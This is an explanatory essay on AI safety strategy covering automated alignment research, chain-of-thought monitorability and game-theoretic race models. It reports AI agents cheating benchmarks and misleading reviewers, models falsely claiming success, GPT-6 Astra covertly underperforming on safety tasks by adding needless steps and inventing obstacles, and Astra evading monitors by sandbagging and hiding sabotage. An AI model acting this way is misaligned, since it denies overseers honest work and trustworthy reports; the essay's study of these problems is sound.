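The required β approaches f but never passes it. Once β reaches f, the right side of the condition is zero, so faster capability research still brings AGI closer but can no longer change which kind of research finishes first.

That is a demanding standard. When β equals f, capability research that completes a tenth of the remaining work on AGI also completes a tenth of the remaining work on safety, so both would finish at the same time even if nobody did dedicated safety research. If β is 2 and f is 10, the same capability research completes only a fiftieth of the remaining safety work.

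β can also be negative, because a stronger model can make an existing safety method stop working, and researchers then have to replace it. The programme with 240 units a year succeeds when β is 0, finishing in 8.3 years against 9.1 for AGI. If β is −3, it needs 9.5 years and fails.

### Better models to study, and more money

Some safety problems don't exist in weak models, or exist in a form too simple to be informative. Christiano's work on debate, for example, had to wait for larger models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports a more general version of this argument, although the paper opposes the conclusion people draw from it. The argument is that preventing an AI takeover requires aligning systems with human or superhuman abilities, and it is often hard to tell whether a result from a weaker system will hold for those.

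Capability progress also brings in revenue because better models sell better, and a developer can spend some of that revenue on safety, but it can also spend it on capabilities. In the extended condition, the safety research needed each year is proportional to g. If there is a near tie and a company's revenue raises the world's capability research by 10%, the world's total safety research must also rise by 10% to preserve the tie. Raising the company's own safety budget by 10% would be enough only if no one else did safety research.

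Companies may also not spend the money as promised. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a news report that the company never kept the promise.

Cheaper safety research would help even if budgets stayed the same. In one recent experiment, an AI agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for running the model, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If an hour of the agent's work is as useful as an hour of a researcher's, the same money buys about 37 times as much work.

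### AI systems as safety researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and asked them to invent training methods that would reduce each one in a small language model. Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The agents continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

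The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises that to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%.

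Chen and colleagues also tried to rule out shortcuts to high scores. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and another AI read their code to check. A method failed if it clearly reduced the small model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and with Petri, a tool in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

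Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. The improvements carried over to the unseen benchmark for every problem, to nearly all the Petri tests, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety worked on seven of the problems. Each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of them. The six who worked on deception closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best method closed 85%. Comparing the agents' best method with the human average exaggerates their advantage. According to Anthropic, that method was only 20% better than the best human one.

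The people also had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. Some agents seem to have exploited this variation. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score. For these reasons, the researchers don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and machines. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

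Another test was closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten problems.

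Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged abilities they hadn't measured. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals were variants of one published technique. Producing such variants is useful engineering, but it shows little about whether agents could find an approach that isn't already in the literature.

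In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a more open problem. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 75% would score 0.75. Two of the researchers scored 0.23 after a week of adjusting existing methods, while nine agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

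But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was only half a point, which could be chance. The researchers suspect they applied the idea badly. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. If that is common, the recovered 0.97 is a large overestimate of the safety progress the $18,000 bought.

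### Safety work that nobody can score

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. Much of safety research has no such number, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it harder to automate than capability research. A capability researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. A safety researcher can't release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to judge what tests on weaker or confined systems imply. People often get these judgments wrong, and they can't reliably train an AI to do better by rewarding the conclusions that look right to them.

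Rewarding an AI for convincing reviewers can also hide its remaining mistakes, a criticism also made of RLHF. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They already see signs of it on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

Another concern is how people will combine evidence from several studies. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if copies of one AI did all five studies, they may share a blind spot. If there is a 5% chance of a shared blind spot that hides the danger, all five will miss it at least once in 20 cases, even though each study looks as reliable as before.

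AI agents can also perform worse on a task when it is described as safety research, which makes them less useful for that research. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a report from OpenAI about its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capability research.

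OpenAI's researchers found no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. One of them, Marcus Williams, thinks it probably finds the tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. This is plausible because safety research often involves jailbreaks and deceptive models, and because an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't behave this way. If these results carried over to real work, a laboratory that used Astra for everything would get only five-eighths as much out of it on safety tasks.

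Automation can therefore greatly speed up safety research and still leave it unfinished when AGI becomes possible. If AI systems doubled the output of both sides, the programme with 240 units a year would produce 480 and outsiders would produce 20. Safety research would finish in 4.2 years, before AGI became possible at 4.5. If the AI systems tripled outside capability research but only doubled safety research, AGI would become possible after 3.7 years, before safety research finished. Chen and colleagues expect a similar imbalance. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes sooner.

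### When a stronger model weakens a safety tool

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI systems to check those steps for signs of cheating or sabotage. This is a cheap and effective safety tool as long as the model needs to write down its plans and doesn't disguise them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

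The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But Astra is harder to read, so the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40, the flags would halve but the misbehaviour would fall by only a fifth. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so it probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

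Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where the problem comes from by measuring how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models that predict text better can solve more without written reasoning, and some new model designs have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, ordinary capability progress causes part of the damage, even if no developer makes a mistake.

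The next release fits that prediction. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. On most alignment tests it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

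The loss of readable reasoning would also make automated safety research harder to check. Chen and colleagues caught their cheating agents partly by reading their chains of thought, where some had planned to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but only because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A successor might be better at research but harder to check, so the same advance could both add to β and subtract from it.

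### Whether safety researchers need a faster frontier

People who want to race to AGI sometimes argue that safety researchers need frontier models, both to study and to help do the research, so slowing down would achieve little because it would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published safety plans that rely partly on help from future AI systems.

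They reply that racing shortens the time each model remains useful before a better one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Suppose a new generation normally arrives every 12 months and a team solves one problem a month. The team would normally solve 12 problems per generation, but in a race it would solve only six. It would get each model sooner, but by the time any given model arrived, it would have solved half as many problems as it would have without the race.

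This is right about work that takes time, but some benefits come with the model itself. In the extended condition, each unit of outside capability research comes with s/g + β units of safety research, where s/g is the work that takes time and β is the benefit that comes with the model. If s is 180, g is 10 and β is 2, the total is 18 + 2, or 20. Doubling g reduces it to 9 + 2, or 11, because racing halves the work researchers have time to do but doesn't change β. The argument for racing works only if nearly all safety progress belongs to β. Automated research mostly doesn't, because an agent may think much faster than a person but still has to wait for training runs, and the most important ones may be long.

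A race could attract enough investment for safety teams to grow and make up for the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because competition gives developers a reason to put both people and AI systems to work on capabilities. They assume the doubling for simplicity and don't estimate how strong either effect would be.

A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps explain why safety research is not enough unless developers can also slow down. In the model, the safety range is the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the level the developer has reached. Technical safety research raises the safety range. Risk evaluation lets the developer see when the frontier is about to pass that range, and capability restraint is the ability to stop at that point.

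For example, suppose the frontier is at level 30 and the safety range is at 40. If the frontier rises by 10 levels a year and the safety range by 5, they meet after two years, at level 50. A developer with restraint then slows to 5 levels a year. If a race pushes the frontier up by 20 levels a year instead, the two meet after eight months, at level 43. Now suppose better models had contributed 3 of the safety range's 5 levels of yearly progress. The race would then raise the safety range by 8 levels a year, but the developer would still reach its limit sooner and at a lower level than without the race, after ten months at level 47.

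Much of safety research involves finding out whether a model is dangerous, including tests for deception and audits for hidden goals. A developer that can't stop gains little from learning that its model is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing makes this research much less useful, even though supporters of a race rely on technical safety research to make the race safe. Their argument is strongest for a developer that has decided in advance to release whatever it builds. A developer that won't stop can still use a bad test result to find out what to fix.

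The need for frontier models also doesn't imply that anyone should build new ones faster. An academic who can't examine the best current model would benefit from access to it without anyone having to train a stronger one.

### Speeding up only the useful capabilities

Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal is more careful, because it aims to accelerate mainly the capabilities an AI needs to automate safety research. They think such an AI must be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual problems. Current models seem to fall furthest short of what safety research requires on conceptual problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore has a project to improve how language models reason about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy.

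Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has suggested improving AI systems' strategic judgement instead. An AI with good judgement might recognise that building its own successor would be too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai adds that if the AI is misaligned, better judgement would help it take over.

The leakage test also applies to these capability projects. A project that yields β units of safety progress for each unit of capability progress has a leakage ratio of 1/β. If f is 10, the project passes only if β is greater than 10. An unusual project could have a β of 15 even if the average for capability research is 2.

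The 2026 critic who praised Greenblatt and Stastny's openness doubts that such projects exist. AI systems are bad at capability research for many of the same reasons they are bad at safety research, such as having poor judgement and being unreliable when nobody can check their answers. Techniques also tend to spread beyond their original purpose. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to reasoning models. A method that made a model better at philosophy might also make it better at choosing which AI experiments to run.

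Bowkis and colleagues' argument gives the proposal some support. If safety research contains more questions whose answers nobody can check than capabilities research does, an AI that reasons well about such questions should help safety more. But the argument doesn't show that it would help safety ten times more, and it is hardest to tell whether an AI has improved on those questions.

The critic's other objection seems stronger. Before people hand safety research over to an AI, they need to trust it as well as find it competent, and trust is probably scarcer. Developers already want AI systems with better research judgement and will probably build them anyway, but they still can't reliably prevent flattery or dishonesty. Astra's results on safety tasks support this, since a more skilled version with the same habit could waste researchers' time in less noticeable ways.

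However, as with RLHF, accelerating capabilities does less harm as well as less good if developers would soon build them anyway. By contrast, work on trustworthiness would still be useful once the capabilities arrived, and it would take less time away from slow projects such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify one. That makes it the better choice for most safety researchers at present, although some of it will also make AI agents more useful for capability research.

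The critic isn't confident that accelerating these capabilities would do more harm than good, and would reconsider if someone improved a narrow ability in a language model with a method that didn't work in other areas. Researchers could test this by training a model on philosophical argument, then measuring how much better it became at conceptual safety problems and at ordinary AI research.

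## How competing developers respond when safety becomes cheaper

A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it to build safer systems. They could instead use it to build more powerful systems at the same risk as before. Their choice depends partly on how fiercely they compete and how much being careful slows them down.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Here s is a probability, not a yearly amount of safety research. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

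A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm receives 0 in a disaster, so the model assumes that a disaster harms them all equally.

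Capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. Because precautions can change a score by at most 1, capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, and skimping on precautions matters more when µ is small.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose two teams know nothing about either team's capability, with e at 1 and µ at 1.5, and both choose a safety level of 0.75. If one team drops to 0.74, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 0.75, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

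Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

They solved the model for three levels of knowledge. In the table, x is a team's own capability, Δ is the winner's capability lead over the second team, and d is en − e + 1. Safety levels can't exceed 1.

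| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Only its own | x / d | dⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least d; otherwise 1 − nµ/((n + 1)d) |
| Everyone's | Δ / e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least e |

Now take two teams with µ at 2 and e at 1, so that d is 2:

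| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. When each team also knows the other's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In the top row, the weaker team would score 1.2 with no precautions, so the stronger team would lose if it went above a safety level of 0.4. In the middle row, the lead is large enough for the stronger team to choose full safety and still win.

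Lower enmity reduces the risk because the weaker team has less reason to compete. If e is 0.5 in the top row, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.8. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.4, so winning would be worth less than 0.4 to it. Losing is worth 0.4, because it gives the weaker team an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. The weaker team therefore doesn't try to overtake, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%.

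### More rivals and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With the same µ and e as in the table, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, from 33.3% to 66.7% if each knows only its own, and from 41.7% to 67.2% if every team knows every team's capability.

However, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when capability dominates and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

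Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for each team to know only its own capability (private information) or every team's (public information) depends on the model's parameters. Public information is generally worse at maximum enmity. But with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 41.7% with public information and 55.6% with private information.

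All this assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then:

Chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Decisiveness, written m, is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

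In the main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, private information is riskier. When two rivals know they are close together, they neglect safety if a tiny advantage decides the race, but quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states that don't know how they compare, and lower decisiveness changes their behaviour less. At every value of m, private information is at least as risky as no state knowing any capabilities, including its own.

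Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible public information might have prevented the rush. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure.

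AI developers can keep unreleased models secret for a while, but they publish test results for the models they release. This puts them closer to the public case, in which rivals know each other's capabilities. According to Amodei, the leading developers are also close in capability. In this model of the race, close and well-informed rivals are the most dangerous combination if small leads decide the outcome. If luck matters more, open reporting of capabilities is safer than secrecy.

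### Spending a safety breakthrough on performance

Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. The safety-performance tradeoff model, available as an interactive tool (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*), shows how competition between AI companies could cancel all of it.

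Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with them, asks readers to imagine that researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. In this scenario, the systems that companies deploy some years later are as risky as before. The new method has made AI safer at any given level of performance, but each company has used it to build a stronger system because its rivals were doing the same.

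Suppose a developer accepts a 10% risk of disaster. Without a breakthrough, a system with a performance of 50 carries that risk, one with 60 carries 20%, and one with 70 carries 40%. Going beyond 70 is prohibitively expensive. If developers raise performance until the risk is back at 10%, or until they reach that limit, breakthroughs of different sizes have these effects:

| The breakthrough divides the risk at every level by | Performance chosen | Risk of disaster |
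|---|---|---|
| 1 (no breakthrough) | 50 | 10% |
| 2 | 60 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 10% |
| 10 | 70 | 4% |

Modeling Cooperation calls the limit the performance boundary. Once developers reach it, they can no longer trade additional safety for better performance, so any further improvement in safety lowers the risk.

Small improvements therefore reduce risk the most among developers reckless enough to be at the boundary already. A developer operating at 70 from the start has a 40% risk, which a method that halves risk would lower to 20%. The same method doesn't lower the risk for a more careful developer at 50, though that developer is still safer, with a 10% risk.

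Modeling Cooperation mentions an important possibility that the analysis omits, which is that a safety improvement might also help researchers push the boundary outwards, as RLHF arguably did. Even developers at the boundary would then show some risk compensation, though probably less than those far from it.

A safety breakthrough could in principle increase overall risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it would happen only if the breakthrough worked at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determined who wins the race.

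Although Armstrong and colleagues didn't include safety breakthroughs, their model can be extended to show how such a rise could happen. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, with µ and e both at 1. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Now give both teams a new method:

| New method | Precautions each team chooses, from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
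| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Halves the speed a team loses through precautions | 1 | 0% |
| Cuts the risk by a third at every level of precautions | 0 | 67% |
| Cuts the risk by half at every level | 0 | 50% |
| Cuts the risk by nine-tenths at every level | 0 | 10% |

Without a new safety method, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so even a ruthless team takes some. If a method cuts the risk by a third at every level of precaution, a team that takes none has a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Both teams then drop all their precautions, and the danger rises. Still stronger methods reduce the danger, because neither team has any precautions left to drop.

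The method that halves the speed lost to each precaution has the opposite effect. Each team gives up as much speed as before and gets twice as much safety. So the kind of safety research people do matters even in a fierce race. A faster way to test models before release gives developers more reason to test. But an emergency shutdown that works equally well on untested models may tempt them to skip the tests, unless the shutdown is very reliable.

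### The safety tax and the price of computing power

The safety tax, another name for the alignment tax, may grow as AI systems become more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In slightly different letters from theirs:

Performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)ᵇ

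Odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing power spent on safety)ᵃ / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and the exponents a and b measure how quickly results grow with computing power. θ is the safety tax. When θ is positive, a stronger system takes more work to make equally safe. It could be negative for a product such as a self-driving car, if customers refuse to buy an unsafe one.

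Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and a developer starts with 4-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster, a 20% risk. Computing power then becomes cheaper, and the developer doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1 and the risk rises to 26%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to nearly 4.8 to 1 and the risk falls to 17%.

When all developers are alike, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than a/b. A tax on chips would therefore help if performance grows faster than developers can make it safe, but do harm if safety keeps up. GPT-6 Astra's less readable reasoning suggests that some safety work gets harder as models improve, but it doesn't show whether θ is greater than a/b across the industry.

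A policymaker might instead give one developer cheap computing power. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can devote its resources to safety. This assumes that the developer wants only to win, and wouldn't use its advantage to get a more powerful AI sooner for its own sake. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, because it increases performance without ending the race.

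Subsidising the more careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety either. Its rival may respond by cutting corners, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for that. If the reckless developer gets the subsidy instead, it has less need to cut corners, and the careful one will sacrifice less safety to catch up than the reckless one would. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the more careful developer often lowers safety when it is only somewhat more careful than its rival. They checked these results numerically for many combinations of values but didn't prove them, so there may be exceptions.

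### Whether a stronger developer can afford more safety

According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, capability research can lead a developer to give up more of its progress for safety. This can happen when the developer cares about the risks but has to hurry, for instance because a competitor is a year behind. If each further gain in capability is worth less to the developer than the last, it will give up more progress for safety as it becomes more capable.

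In the two-team race, this would raise the stronger team's capability from 1.6 to 1.9 while its rival's stays at 1.2. If both teams know each other's capability and enmity is 1, the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.7 and the risk falls from 60% to 30%.

But Redwood Research adds that advances spread between AI companies, which weakens the effect. If the rival gets two-thirds of the improvement, the lead is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If it gets all of the improvement, the risk returns to 60%. If the weaker team makes the same advance and keeps it secret from the stronger one, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. The argument therefore supports capability research only by a careful leader that can keep most of the results to itself, and any team can believe it fits that description.

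### Safety findings that also help rivals

Suppose a safety study costs $10 million and would save each of three companies $6 million by making a disaster less likely. Together they would save $18 million, so the study is worth doing. But any one company would lose $4 million by paying for it alone, and each would prefer another to pay. Economists call such a study a public good. A company would, however, fund a capability project that cost the same and earned it $12 million.

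A race makes the problem worse. If rivals use the finding to build stronger systems instead of safer ones, the company that paid for the research has also helped them overtake it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of their model where the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running its own dangerous tests. Overall safety in this version is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Each state bears the whole slowdown from its own precautions, but its rival gets part of the benefit. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, when both states' safety levels count equally, states choose 55% as much safety as they do when only the winner's level counts.

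This has been compared with pollution. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions. The proposed explanation is that more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays in the country that makes the cut.

Companies such as Anthropic do share some safety work, and a rival's disaster would hurt them too. The models predict that developers will do some of this research, but too little. The shortfall should be greatest for findings that make rivals' products better, and a limit on leakage would also be a reason not to publish those findings. Governments and foundations have more reason to pay for work such as better tests for dangerous behaviour, which helps every developer without making any of them much faster.

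### An experiment with people in a race

Models like these assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people playing such a race online for money. Their experiment builds on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model by Han and others in which safe development costs more and is slower.

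Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points against a rival that chose Safe and 2 against one that chose Unsafe, while choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

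Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything earned in the race. It applied only to a player who won or tied, and it equalled a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player could expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
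|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, the players do much better if both stay safe, but each can nearly double its expected points by making one unsafe choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups chose Safe almost equally often.

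The findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory, because they came from a later search for other patterns. The clearest is that participants responded to their rival's choices. After choosing Safe, they had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Part of this may be because some pairs took more risks throughout. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

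The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe, participants who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely than those behind to choose it again. In theory, too, being behind doesn't always lead to recklessness. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable.

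The failed prediction about risk levels may be more informative about risk compensation. Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% resembles a safety breakthrough that removes a third of the danger at any speed. If people had compensated, they would have chosen Unsafe more often at 60%. They didn't measurably do so, and if the rate of Unsafe choices stays the same, the danger falls by the full third.

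Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved. It differed significantly from the other two, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the difference. A caption describes more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regression estimates point to less. Even if people did compensate at 10%, they couldn't have cancelled the benefit entirely, because a player could easily reach the game's performance boundary, choosing Unsafe in every round, and still face a risk of only 10%.

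Real developers can keep increasing performance for much longer than nine rounds. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm people outside the race. A company that stands to gain market share while others bear most of the danger has more reason than these players had to offset safety improvements by taking more risk.

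## When competing developers slow down to let safety research catch up

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why developers find it so hard to slow down together.

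In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down in return for a rival doing the same. Real developers can watch each other and change speed.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Two months later, the same two economists modeled pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, like the safety range in Carlsmith's toy model, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not occurred yet. The hazard can grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

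A firm's capability raises its own profit at rate u and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate v. (The letters used here differ slightly from the paper's.) The firms race if both always go at full speed. They pace themselves if both advance at speed g once they are level on the threshold. If one firm falls behind, it hurries to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

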